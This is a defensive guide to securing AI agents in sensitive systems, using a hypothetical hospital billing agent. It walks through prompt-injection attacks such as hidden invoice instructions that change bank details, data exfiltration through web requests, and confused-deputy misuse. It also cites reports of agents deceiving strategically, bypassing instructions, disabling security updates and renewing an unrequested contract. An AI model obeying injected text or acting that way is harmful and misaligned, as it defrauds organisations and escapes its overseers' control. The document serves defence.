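# Security recommendations for AI agents in sensitive systems: critical actions, hosting and audit logs

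## What the recommendations ask for, and why

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human intervention. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers questions, an agent can look up a record, draft a reply and send it. To act, the model writes a tool call, which is a request for an operation such as reading a file or making a payment, and the software around the model runs it. As organisations connect agents to their e-mail, accounts and customer records, security agencies have begun to advise them on how to do so safely.

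Three measures recur in the recommendations. An organisation should not let an agent carry out critical actions unattended. It should host the agent and its data where the protection matches the data's sensitivity. It should also keep an audit log, a protected record of what the agent received, decided and did, so that someone can later reconstruct events. *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024), a guide from the French national cybersecurity agency (ANSSI), includes all three. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with American, Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies, gives fuller advice on agents.

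A sensitive system is an information system whose data or functions would cause serious harm if someone leaked, altered or stopped them. A critical action is one with a major effect on the business, its assets, its infrastructure or people. For example, a hypothetical hospital billing agent might read incoming email, look up patient files, prepare refunds and supplier payments, and change the bank details that the hospital holds for its suppliers. The system it works on is sensitive because it holds health data and moves money. Most of the agent's individual tool calls, such as opening an invoice or finding an account, do little harm. But a few can cause serious harm, because the hospital may never recover money sent to the wrong account.

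### Why ordinary security is not enough

ANSSI treats a generative AI system as a business application first, and asks for the same security baseline as for any other. So the hospital still has to patch its servers, control its passwords and divide up its network. ASD's ACSC and its partners likewise tell organisations to manage AI risks within their existing security frameworks, not as a separate discipline. But engineers developed much of that baseline for software whose behaviour they could specify in advance, and nobody can fully specify an agent's behaviour.

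Most large language models can give different outputs for the same input, as ANSSI points out, so an agent may also act differently when given the same task twice. A conventional accounting program, by contrast, will normally process the same invoice the same way each time. ASD's ACSC and its partners attribute the variation in agents' actions to randomness in the model, differences in the text the model is given, and changes in the agent's environment. A hundred correct refunds in testing are therefore good evidence that the next one will be correct, but they don't guarantee it.

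Models also produce hallucinations, which ANSSI defines as erroneous content with no basis in real data. ASD's ACSC and its partners attribute this to how developers typically train models, which is to produce text that resembles what people rate highly rather than to recognise when a question lies beyond what the model knows. Giving the model access to real records only partly helps, because it may still draw on its internal knowledge without marking where. An attentive reader may catch a false sentence from a chatbot, but the billing agent could put a false amount in a tool call, and the payment software would process it like a correct one.

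The third difficulty is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the model reads and the model follows them as if they came from its user. This works because the model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. The attacker does not need access to the agent. ANSSI gives a received e-mail and a web page from a search as typical places for such instructions, and ASD's ACSC and its partners describe phishing e-mails with hidden prompts that make an e-mail-monitoring agent download malware.

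At the hospital, an outsider might send an invoice in the name of a real supplier, with an instruction in the small print to update the supplier's bank details before processing it. The agent opens the message, as it should, and the instruction enters the model's context with the rest of the text. The model then issues a tool call to change the supplier's account number. The billing software confirms that the agent's account has the right to change bank details and makes the change. The next payment meant for the supplier goes to the outsider.

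Nobody stole a password in this case, and every access check worked. Security engineers call this pattern a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone who lacks permission for an action manipulates a trusted program that has it. ASD's ACSC and its partners note that actions under a trusted agent's identity leave log entries that look legitimate, which delays detection. A forged letter can also fool a human clerk, but clerks do not normally follow instructions in the small print of an invoice.

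The same agencies recommend filters that look for malicious instructions, but concede that strong control of inputs only partially mitigates the common risks. The organisation therefore has to limit what an agent can do once a malicious instruction has got through. CERT-FR's *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (2026), a threat summary from ANSSI's incident response team, warns that without strict separation, an attacker who compromises an AI system could reach the data it processes and damage the integrity of the systems connected to it. Much of the case for these measures rests more on how the systems work and on precaution than on a long record of incidents.

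### What ANSSI asked for in 2024

ANSSI's guide, published on 29 April 2024, contains thirty-five recommendations (R1 to R35) covering an AI system's training, deployment and everyday use. Five matter most for an agent in a sensitive system. ANSSI recommends preventing critical actions from running automatically (R9) and limiting or prohibiting automated actions triggered by uncontrolled inputs, meaning content that outsiders can write and the agent reads (R27). It recommends hosting consistent with the project's security needs (R11) and, when a sensitive or critical AI system is deployed in a public cloud, a provider with SecNumCloud, ANSSI's qualification for cloud services (R14). It also recommends logging all processing, including calls to plugins, the add-ons that connect a model to other applications (R29).

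In R9, ANSSI writes that an AI system "must be configured so that it cannot automatically execute critical IS ...", where IS means information system. This restricts automatic execution but still allows agents to be used in payments. Some of ANSSI's examples are actions critical to the business, namely banking transactions, the production of public content and anything with a physical impact on people. Others concern infrastructure, such as reconfiguring network components, creating privileged users or deploying virtual machines. The hospital's refunds and supplier payments are banking transactions, so R9 covers them.

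The scope of R9 depends on the word "automatically", which the rest of the guide suggests means without human validation. In the passage leading up to R9, ANSSI rules out critical decisions "without human intervention". Its example of an intervention is validation in an HMI (human-machine interface), in practice a screen where a person confirms. In the summary at the front of the guide, ANSSI asks for human validation where the system's interactions with other applications are critical to the organisation, which would make no sense if ANSSI meant to forbid those interactions outright. Just before R27, it calls the use of uncontrolled data more problematic when an action runs without human validation, and refers the reader to R9.

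The billing agent may therefore find the invoice, match it to the order, fill in the payment and pass it to an accounts clerk, but it may not send the money. Campus Cyber's *Guide d'implémentation des recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative* (2026) interprets R9 the same way. A working group at Campus Cyber, a French cybersecurity hub, turned each of ANSSI's recommendations into practical steps. Its members come from banks, consultancies and industrial firms. For R9, the group tells organisations to make an inventory of critical actions, identify which ones AI systems already perform, and build a human intervention into critical processes. Its fallback measure is validation by a high-level committee.

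One sentence in the ANSSI guide could be read as slightly stricter. The agency calls it important not to use an AI system to automate critical administrative actions on technical infrastructure, such as automatically deploying network configurations and firewall rules. Even this advice is about automation, so it seems to allow an agent to draft a firewall rule that an administrator then applies. A cautious organisation might still prefer to keep agents away from such work altogether.

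ANSSI wants a person there because, it argues, human discernment helps to reduce the risk of dangerous scenarios. That reason implies that the person should examine the action before approving it, since a clerk who clicks "approve" without looking meets the wording of R9 but contributes no discernment.

### The limits of the guide

The recommendations in ANSSI's guide, *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative* (2024), are not binding unless a regulation makes them so. The French original prevails over the English translation. ANSSI provides the recommendations as is, based on the threats known at the time of publication, and wants an organisation's own administrators or security managers to validate them before applying them. The guide does not cover privacy or the protection of personal data, which ANSSI considers outside its expertise, and it refers readers to other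 bodies, including the CNIL, the French data protection authority. This is a large omission for a hospital, because following the guide does not settle whether the billing agent may lawfully process patient files.

The recommendations have a narrower scope than R9 might suggest. ANSSI wrote mainly for four uses: summarising documentation, finding information or generating text from a body of documents, chatbots, and generating source code. These don't include agents that take actions such as paying suppliers. Campus Cyber notes in its preamble that the guide does not deal with agentic systems. But in its entry on risk analysis, it asks organisations to identify the effects of a wrong answer, such as triggering an automatic action in an agentic system, and refers them to R9.

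ANSSI did foresee models connected to other software. It describes plugins that link an AI system to business applications, and in one of its attack scenarios an intruder takes over a plugin and injects malicious commands while the system acts on such an application. It did not work through the case of a model that plans a long chain of steps, keeps a memory between them and hands tasks to other agents. Still, the reasons behind R9 and R27 apply to agents at least as strongly as to chatbots, since an agent can act on a wrong output before anyone has read it. It is therefore fair to apply both recommendations to agents, but it would be rash to assume they cover everything an agent can do.

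### From generative AI to agents

In February 2025, for the AI Action Summit in Paris, nineteen agencies from eighteen countries co-signed ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), a joint analysis of the cyber risks of AI. They advise organisations to adjust an AI system's autonomy to the risk analysis, the business need and how critical its actions are, with human validation where necessary. They warn that attackers could use prompt injection through outside sources to extract sensitive information or run malicious commands remotely, and consider this especially serious where the AI system connects to industrial equipment. They also warn that people who lack training may rely too heavily on automation and fail to notice when the system behaves oddly.

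The joint analysis is softer than R9 on critical actions. Its checklist asks organisations to "limit" the use of AI systems for automating critical actions on other information systems. The difference also appears in the French texts, so translation doesn't explain it. R9 opens with *proscrire* (prohibit), while ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l'IA* (2025), the French version of the joint analysis, uses *limiter* in an otherwise very similar phrase. ANSSI gives no reason. A high-level document with so many signatories may have needed to leave more room, but that is a guess. The joint analysis does not withdraw R9, and a year later CERT-FR still referred readers to the 2024 guide for recommendations, so an organisation in France would be unwise to treat the softer verb as a relaxation.

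*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* followed with guidance on AI agents. The law firm A&O Shearman dates it to 1 May 2026 in *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). The guidance, by ASD's ACSC and its partners, sorts the risks into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

Privilege risks arise when agents have more access than their tasks need. The agencies' scenario for these risks resembles the hospital's. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, e-mail and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. Design and configuration risks come from earlier choices, such as checking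 a permission at start-up instead of at every request, or running agents side by side with no barrier between them. In the scenario for these risks, an attacker gets in through a third-party scheduling component in a customer support system and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

Behaviour risks can arise without an attacker. For example, an agent meant to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they require reboots. The agencies also report that some AI systems have shown they can deceive strategically, by giving false information or hiding what they can do. Structural risks arise where several agents and tools depend on one another, so that one agent accepts another's hallucination as fact and a small fault spreads. Accountability risks arise when several agents share a job, such as approving payments, and the outcome is wrong. Fragmented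 logs and opaque reasoning can then make it hard to find out which component, or whose design decision, was at fault.

The five countries' agencies agree with R9 on critical actions and give more detail. They recommend that organisations prevent agents from executing high-impact actions without prior human approval, and that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide when approval is necessary. ANSSI later published its own guide on agents, *Sécuriser un système IA agentique* ("Securing an agentic AI system"), on 30 October 2026. It is part of a collection of short guides primarily for security professionals such as security managers and architects.

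### Keeping agents out of sensitive work, or securing them there

In the introduction to their guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partners advise that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The billing agent meets neither condition. This advice fits poorly with much of the rest of the guidance. The same introduction opens by observing that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, where they support mission-critical capabilities. Many of the controls that follow guard against harms that a low-risk, non-sensitive task could hardly cause, such as the deletion of critical records.

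The agencies say that until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. They recommend starting with clearly defined low-risk tasks and widening an agent's access and autonomy in phases, as continuous evaluation justifies it. The restriction can therefore be read as a starting point, and the controls as what an organisation needs to move beyond it, which eases the tension. The controls are also useful to organisations that keep to the restriction, because an agent approved for harmless work can drift into riskier work, and the agencies ask for mechanisms to stop that. However, they do not say what evidence would show that practices had matured enough, and an organisation eager to deploy will be tempted to conclude that they have.

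ANSSI, by contrast, accepted in 2024 that an organisation may run an AI system on sensitive data, provided that the hosting is suitable, the system takes no critical actions unattended, and there is a full log. Under the French guide, the hospital could go ahead with its billing agent on those conditions, whereas the five countries' agencies would advise it to wait or give the agent a different task.

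The second option is often useful. An agent that sorts incoming mail and flags overdue invoices, with no access to patient files or suppliers' bank details, still does part of the job and comes much closer to the agencies' restriction. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, or whether the organisation could simplify or drop it. If the hospital still wants the full version, a named manager should decide whether to depart from the 2026 advice and justify the departure in writing. Human approval, protected hosting and a good log would reduce the danger, but paying suppliers from patient-linked records would still not be a low-risk task.

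## Deciding which actions are critical

An organisation has to decide which actions are critical before it can stop its agent carrying them out unattended. ASD's ACSC and its partners leave that decision to the system's designers or operators. This is sensible because a model misled by a malicious e-mail will probably also misjudge how serious its next step is. To make the decision, the designers or operators list every operation the agent can perform, describe the worst result of each, rate that result, and assign the operation to a class.

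### From a list of tools to four classes

The list must cover individual operations, because most tools permit several. A connection to the hospital's accounting software may let the agent read, correct, delete or pay an invoice, and these operations do not belong in the same class. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, warns that approving a familiar service does not mean approving everything it can do. An update may also let a read-only connector write, so OpenAI recommends blocking new operations until their owner has reviewed them. Whoever compiles the list should base it on the permissions the software actually grants and review it after each update.

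For each operation, the hospital then writes down what would happen if the agent performed it with the worst possible arguments (the values in a tool call, such as an amount or an account number) and as often as the software allows. OpenAI calls this the "maximum completed effect", meaning the most serious outcome an agent can produce before a further independent decision. If the agent changes a supplier's bank details, for example, every payment the hospital makes to that supplier could go to the wrong account until somebody notices. ANSSI likewise recommends that the risk analysis cover the indirect effects of wrong or malicious answers as well as the direct ones (R2).

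The next step is to rate each action. ASD's ACSC and its partners ask organisations to classify agent actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, but provide no scale. Three levels for each are enough for the hospital if it defines them in its own terms. For example, it might rate impact as high if an action costs more than 5,000 euros, exposes many patients' data or interrupts care. The reversibility rating should reflect how long a correction takes and who has to cooperate, so a mistaken payment that only the recipient can return should not count as reversible.

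Likelihood deserves less weight than impact and reversibility. A hospital with a new agent has few records from which to estimate it, and an attacker may be able to trigger a rare error on demand. Risk registers that multiply impact by likelihood hide this problem. On a scale of one to three, a disastrous but unlikely action scores 3 × 1 = 3, the same as a trivial mistake that happens every day (1 × 3). Low likelihood alone should never move a high-impact, irreversible operation into a less critical class.

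Four classes of operation are enough to carry out the advice from ANSSI and from ASD's ACSC and its partners, though neither source prescribes a set of classes. The agent may perform free operations unattended and without limit, and capped operations unattended up to a fixed amount or number. For operations that need human approval, a named person has to decide on each specified action before it runs. Operations in the last class are never available, because the agent's account lacks the permission to perform them.

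Low-impact operations that a clerk can easily undo can go in the free class. The capped class suits operations that the hospital could tolerate going wrong once but not a thousand times. High-impact operations need at least approval. The agent should never have access to an operation that its task does not require or that would let it loosen its own restrictions. For example, ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges.

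For actions with moderate stakes, the same agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree before the action runs. This may catch random errors. But agents that have read the same malicious e-mail may all make the same mistake, so their agreement is a poor substitute for human approval where outsiders can reach them.

### Examples to start from

ANSSI's examples in R9 give the hospital a first list of critical actions. The business examples are bank transactions, public content and physical effects on people. The infrastructure examples are network changes, privileged accounts and new virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Any of these that the agent can perform should start in the approval class, and anyone who wants a lighter class should have to justify it.

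The business actions cause harm directly, as when money leaves the account or patients act on a false notice on the hospital's website. The infrastructure actions are dangerous mainly because they make later harm possible. A privileged account lets whoever controls it perform many other operations. A changed network rule can open a path to patient files, and a new virtual machine can give an intruder an unmonitored place to work. A billing agent needs none of these infrastructure actions, so the hospital can put them all in the never-available class.

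ASD's ACSC and its partners give their own examples of actions where errors have serious consequences: system resets, network egress (sending data out of the organisation's network) and the deletion of critical records. Neither list is complete, and ANSSI ends both of its groups with "etc."

### Amounts, recipients and totals

A tool's name is rarely enough to classify its actions. "Update supplier record" covers both correcting a postcode and replacing an account number. A 40-euro refund to the card used to pay the bill can only go to someone who has paid the hospital, while the same refund to a new account can go to anyone. The hospital therefore has to split such operations by their arguments and classify each part separately.

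A limit on each action does not prevent harm that builds up over many actions. Suppose the hospital lets the agent make refunds of up to 200 euros unattended. The agent misreads a change in prices and concludes that 400 patients have overpaid by an average of 60 euros. No single refund exceeds the limit, but the agent pays out 400 × 60 = 24,000 euros in one day. A daily cap of 1,500 euros would have stopped it after about 25 refunds.

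The right daily cap depends on how soon the hospital would notice a problem. If staff compare refunds with invoices once a week, a cap of 1,500 euros a day still permits a loss of 10,500 euros between checks. The hospital should either set the cap low enough that it could bear the total loss between checks, or check more often. Caps can also limit things other than money, such as the number of patient files the agent opens in an hour.

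It is debatable whether R9 allows any unattended refunds. ANSSI lists banking transactions without setting a minimum amount, so a hospital that follows R9 literally will send even a 12-euro refund to a clerk. But the passage leading up to R9 concerns decisions with a major impact on the business, assets or people, and a small refund under a tight daily cap hardly has that kind of impact. The hospital could defend an exception on that ground if it records its reasons, but only with the daily cap in place.

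Even limits on amounts and recipients don't account for the purpose of an action. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but the renewal would commit the organisation to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign. An employee would recognise a new commitment and refer it to someone, and conventional software would stop because its rules don't cover the case. The hospital can write the purpose into the operation, so that "pay an invoice that matches an approved order" is one entry and "pay anything else" is another.

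### When outsiders can write what the agent reads

An agent that reads uncontrolled input needs a second test in addition to ratings based on accidental errors, because prompt injection may let an outsider choose both the operation and its arguments. This test is based on ANSSI's recommendation to limit or prohibit the automated actions that such input triggers (R27). Campus Cyber advises organisations to apply R27 by having a person validate these actions, depending on their impact and risk, and by restricting the rights of the AI system's account.

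Some of this input is easy to overlook. Besides the billing agent's inbox, it arrives through the comment box on the hospital's payment form and the reference that a payer types on a bank transfer. Mail from a known supplier also counts, because an attacker may have taken over the supplier's mailbox.

Two other rules concern combinations of capabilities. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker can then plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the agent fetch the private data and send it out. Any tool that makes a web request can send data, even one that only loads an image, because the model can write a patient's details into the image's address, where the owner of the server will see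 them. Willison cites a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, that combined all three capabilities in a single tool because it could read public reports that anyone can file, open private code and publish changes.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) draws on the trifecta and on Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a rule for browser programmers against combining untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. In Meta's rule, an agent may have no more than two of these properties within a session:

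- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state (alter a record or a balance, for example) or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three in one session, the agent should not run autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval or another reliable means of validation.

Both rules restrict what an agent can do because nobody can yet filter out malicious instructions reliably. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, reports that a team of fourteen researchers attacked twelve published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

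Willison also concedes that the trifecta covers only data theft, and he welcomes Meta's addition of state changes. Suppose the billing agent could read e-mail and change suppliers' bank details but could not send data out. The trifecta would not rule out this combination. The Rule of Two would require supervision, and R27 would also restrict the change to the bank details.

R27 also applies in cases that the Rule of Two permits. For example, an agent with no access to private data might read public web pages and post health notices on the hospital's website. It has only properties A and C, yet a planted instruction could make it publish dangerous advice. R27 covers this agent because its only conditions are uncontrolled input and an automatic action. However, R27 has the loosest wording of the three, since an organisation could call almost any restriction a limit.

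All three leave out agents that read only trusted data. Under the Rule of Two, an agent that reads only the hospital's own order book could pay suppliers without human approval, so a hallucinated amount would go through. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges. The hospital therefore also needs to rate actions by their consequences.

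The Rule of Two also depends on what counts as a session. Meta treats a session with a fresh context as a new start, and accepts some configuration changes within a session. For example, an agent might browse the internet first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. But a fresh context only helps if nothing harmful carries over. If a supplier's e-mail contains a hidden instruction, and the agent saves a summary of that e-mail and reads it in the next session, the instruction may carry over too.

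The billing agent has all three properties. Meta offers three remedies for a similar e-mail assistant. The hospital could accept mail only from trusted senders, but that would defeat the purpose of an inbox for patients and suppliers. It could cut off the agent's access to sensitive data, but then the agent could not match a payment to a patient. That leaves the last remedy, holding the agent's actions until a person approves them.

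### The hospital's table

The table below applies both tests to the billing agent. The likelihood ratings are for accidental errors only, and the limits are illustrative.

| Operation | Worst result | Impact | Likelihood | Reversible? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an incoming e-mail | Hidden instructions reach the model | Low by itself | High | Yes, by ending the session | Free |
| Save a draft reply | A clerk wastes time on a wrong draft | Low | Medium | Yes | Free |
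| Open a patient's billing file | The agent gathers data on many patients | Medium for one file, high for many | Medium | No, once data has leaked | Capped at one patient per request and 100 files a day |
| Refund up to 200 euros to the card that paid | Hundreds of wrong refunds | Low for one, high for many | Medium | Partly | Capped at 1,500 euros a day; needs human approval if the session contains uncontrolled input |
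| Send an e-mail outside the hospital | Patient data reaches a stranger | High | Medium | No | Needs human approval |
| Pay a supplier's invoice | Money goes to a fraudster | High | Low | Rarely | Needs human approval |
| Change a supplier's bank details | All later payments go to a fraudster | High | Low | Rarely | Needs human approval |
| Delete a billing record | The hospital cannot show what a patient owes | High | Low | Only from a good backup | Needs human approval |
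| Change its own permissions | Every other limit in the table fails | High | Low | Too late to help | Never available |

Only refunds change class under the second test. Since the agent works mostly in the inbox, nearly all refunds will in practice need a clerk's approval. The exception would be refunds from a separate session that looks for double payments in the hospital's own records, with the free-text fields removed. Refunds above 200 euros, or to any other account, always need approval. Software outside the model must enforce these classes.

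### Hard cases

Steps that each look harmless can add up to a critical action. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated. Suppose, for example, that a clerk calls the supplier on the number in the file before approving new bank details. An attacker who first gets the agent to change that number will answer the call and confirm the fraudulent details. Changing a supplier's phone number therefore belongs in the same class as changing its bank details, even though it looks like a free operation.

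OpenAI recommends reviewing capabilities both alone and in combination. The nine operations in the table form 36 pairs, which two people could go through in an afternoon. For each pair, they would ask whether one operation supplies what the other needs or disables a check on it. There are too many longer chains to list, which is another reason to put limits on the final payment or message.

Reading data can also be a critical action, even though it changes nothing. OpenAI points out that requiring approval before an agent sends a message does not undo its reading of sensitive records or prevent disclosure by another route. A web search can disclose them too, since a query containing a patient's name and diagnosis sends both to the search company. If an outside provider runs the model, every file the agent opens may also go to that provider. The hospital should therefore treat web searches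 as external communication and limit the agent's file access, even though it already controls outgoing e-mail.

Whether a draft is harmless depends on what happens to it next. A reply that a clerk must read before it is sent does little damage. But if the agent saves a payment file in a folder that the banking software processes automatically at six o'clock, saving the file in effect makes the payment. Staff who forward drafts without reading them create the same problem. ANSSI asks for attention to such indirect routes, and gives the example of an AI system that inserts a malicious link into content it generates for another application. The hospital should classify each draft by what will happen if nobody intervenes.

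Whether a deletion can be reversed depends on how the hospital makes, keeps and restores its backups. If it backs up at midnight and the agent deletes a record at five in the afternoon, the backup lacks that day's entries. If it keeps backups for thirty days but doesn't notice the deletion until the end of the quarter, it may have no copy left. If it can only restore the whole database, recovering one record may overwrite work done since the backup. Deletion can move to the capped class once staff have restored a single record in a test and the agent has no access to the backups. For logs, however, ASD's ACSC and its partners want deletion requests quarantined until a person has reviewed and approved them.

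### Is "critical" too vague to apply?

This guidance arguably does not define "critical". ANSSI gives examples without thresholds, and ASD's ACSC and its partners name three criteria without a scale. Two hospitals could follow the same advice and classify the same refund differently. A project team under pressure to show savings could also decide that an inconvenient action is not critical. Campus Cyber suggests looking for actions that count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act or the organisation's own scale. However, the Act mainly classifies whole systems by their use, so it is little help in classifying a single refund.

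The usual argument for letting each organisation decide which actions are critical is that only it knows how much an action could harm it. A loss of 24,000 euros might only embarrass a large university hospital but leave a small clinic unable to pay its staff on time. A national agency could not set one threshold for both, and a fixed list of critical actions would also miss those that agents could take with new tools next year.

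The reply is right about who should set the thresholds, but they still need to be written down. Before the agent goes live, the hospital should state its limits in euros, numbers of patients and hours of interruption. Someone who would answer for the loss, such as the finance director, should sign them, not the project team alone. Two people can then classify the operations separately and compare their results. If they still disagree after discussion, the stricter class should apply. Some cases will remain borderline, but most of the dangerous operations will not, and few people would dispute that an agent shouldn't change a supplier's bank details on the basis of an e-mail.

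## Blocking critical actions outside the model

A block on a critical action has to be somewhere the model cannot change it, in the permissions of the agent's account and in software that checks each tool call. If the hospital only writes "never change a supplier's bank details" in the agent's instructions, a good model will comply nearly all the time, but an attacker's e-mail can mislead it into breaking the rule.

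### Why an instruction is not a prohibition

A model receives its system prompt, the developers' standing instructions, as text, along with the clerk's request and any e-mails it has opened. Developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than the rest. An instruction against changing bank details therefore makes the model less likely to write a tool call that changes them, but it cannot stop a call the model has already written. The billing software will make the change if the agent's account has permission.

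Even a low failure rate is a problem, because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose the instruction fails against one in every 1,000 malicious e-mails, and an attacker sends 500. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. A real attacker would probably improve those odds by learning which wordings come closest to working. Instructions can also fail without an attack. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives.

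Other defences that depend on a model's behaviour have the same weakness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that train models to resist injected instructions, or that filter or mark the text a model reads. It concludes that these methods generally rely on learned behaviour and give no hard guarantee. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. This agent may notice things that fixed rules miss, but it gives no hard guarantee either, because the attacker's text may reach it too. The hospital should therefore let the second agent add a refusal but never overturn one.

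The written instruction is still useful because a model that has been told it cannot change bank details is more likely to pass the request to a clerk than to keep making calls that fail.

### One tool call, step by step

A policy gateway is software outside the model that checks each tool call against fixed rules before the call runs. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend the same thing, which they call a "centralised policy decision point", and want it to check identity and authorisation for each request. If the billing agent reads the fraudulent invoice with new bank details in the small print and the model follows the hidden instruction, the gateway still checks any resulting tool call before it runs.

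1. Proposal. The model writes a tool call to change the account number of supplier 4471. So far this is only text, and the supplier's record is unchanged.
2. Parsing. The gateway converts the text into a fixed form: an operation, a supplier number and an account number. It rejects unknown operations and extra fields. It also ignores any explanation the model adds, since "the finance director has approved this" may come straight from the attacker's e-mail.
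3. Check of identity and arguments. The gateway establishes which agent is calling and which employee started the session. It relies on cryptographic keys and its own session records for this, never on the text of the call. Then it looks up the supplier in the hospital's register.
4. Decision. The gateway applies the rule for this operation and allows the call, refuses it or holds it for a person. It refuses any operation that has no rule. Here nobody has approved the change, so the gateway holds the call and notifies the accounts office.
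5. Short-lived credential. If someone approves the change, the gateway obtains a credential that works for this operation on this supplier for, say, one minute. The agent never receives it.
6. Execution. The gateway sends the call with exactly the values that the person approved, and the billing software checks the credential. If no answer comes back, the gateway finds out whether the change went through before it tries again. With a payment, a blind retry could send the money twice.
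7. Record. The gateway writes the call, the decision, the version of the rule and the result to a log that the agent cannot alter. It records refused calls as well, because a series of refusals may be the first sign of an attack.

The fifth step follows the same agencies' advice to use just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions and to replace long-lived secrets with ones that expire when the job is done. Someone who steals the credential can do little with it because it works for only one supplier and expires after one minute.

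The rule for the fourth step can be short enough for the finance director to read:

```
Change a supplier's bank details

REFUSE  if the supplier is not in the register,
        or the account number has an invalid format.

A control outside the model holds any change to a supplier's account number for the accounts office unless the change has a valid approval. The approval must name the supplier and the exact account number, come from a person with the right to approve such changes, be less than four hours old, and not have been used for an earlier change.

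ALLOW   otherwise, once.
```

The gateway can check every line against its own records, without relying on a model's judgement. Because the approval names the exact account number, the agent cannot get approval for one account and then submit another. The person who approves the change is responsible for checking that the new account belongs to the supplier, since the rule does not establish this.

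A gateway controls only the calls that pass through it. If the agent can run commands on a server, or finds a password in a file, it can reach the billing software without going through the gateway. The hospital therefore has to keep all of that software's credentials out of the agent's reach and close the agent's other network routes to it. The gateway also becomes an attractive target for attackers, since it can obtain any credential the agent might need. Its administrators should follow ANSSI's advice on privileged operations (R10), which includes using dedicated accounts and a dedicated workstation.

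If the gateway fails, the agent's calls should stop, because otherwise an attacker could remove the block by crashing the gateway. During the outage, clerks would process invoices by hand, using the kind of fallback procedure that ANSSI recommends for any service that depends on an AI system (R15).

### How much access to give

ASD's ACSC and its partners ask organisations to limit each agent to the exact resources, operations and timeframes its task requires, a principle known as least privilege. An agent whose account has fewer permissions can do less damage if the gateway's rules are wrong.

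The safest choice is to give the agent no access to the critical action, and this often creates less extra work than expected. A hospital, for example, may change only a few suppliers' bank details in a month. The agent could fill in a form, and a clerk could check it and type the new number into the billing software. If the hospital finds this workable, it should remove the permission from the agent's account, and it won't need the rule above.

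A read-only account suits an agent that answers questions about invoices. The restriction has to be enforced in the database or the billing software, because a tool called "look up supplier" may run under an account that can also write. Read-only access doesn't prevent the agent from disclosing what it reads.

For an agent that needs write access, the hospital can use an allow list, which names the permitted operations and blocks all others, or a deny list, which names the forbidden operations and permits the rest. If an update to the billing software added a "merge suppliers" operation that copies bank details from one record to another, a deny list written before the update would let it through, while an allow list would block it until someone had reviewed it. The allow list takes some staff time because it also blocks harmless new operations.

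ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend an allow list for tools and their versions, and mention deny lists among the hard constraints on an agent. A short deny list can protect against mistakes in the allow list, for example by blocking changes to permissions even if the allow list permits them. Neither list helps much if an entry is too broad. If the allow list permits "run a database query", the agent can do anything that its database account can do.

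### Checks at start-up and at every call

Checking permissions only once, when the agent starts, is simpler than checking them at every call, but it misses any changes during the session. In the customer support scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners, the agent keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions after the attacker gets in, which exposes account-management functions that should have required a fresh check each time.

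The billing agent would have this problem if it were checked only at the start of a session. Suppose it starts at eight with permission to make small refunds unattended. At nine it opens an e-mail from outside, after which every refund in that session needs a clerk's approval. At ten the employee who started the session loses the right to issue refunds. A check at eight cannot account for either change, or for the running total of refunds against the daily cap.

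Checking every call makes the agent dependent on the gateway and adds a delay, though the delay will usually be small compared with the time the model takes to write the call. A check at start-up may be enough for reading a price list, but critical actions need a check on every call.

### The confused deputy

The procurement scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners shows how an organisation can create a confused deputy by accident. The organisation gave the procurement agent broad access to reduce friction, and over time other agents came to accept whatever it did. After compromising a minor tool, the attacker could use carefully written requests to make the agent misuse its access. The contract and payment systems allow the action because the agent has permission to perform it, and they don't check who requested it.

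One remedy is to send the requester's identity with each call and allow only actions that both the agent and the requester have permission to take. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The insider does not belong to the privileged IT group, but the agent's account can delete logs, so the agent deletes them. Checking the insider's permissions as well as the agent's would have blocked the deletion.

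That remedy does not solve the hospital's problem with the fraudulent invoice. The session belongs to an accounts clerk who may be authorised to change bank details, so both identities can pass the check. The gateway cannot detect that the request originated in the small print of an e-mail. The rule above therefore requires approval for the specific change instead of relying on the clerk's general rights.

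These limits would not last if the agent could loosen them. In addition to the ban on agents modifying their own privileges, ASD's ACSC and its partners want agents to pass on their rights only with approval, and want each delegation to have an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

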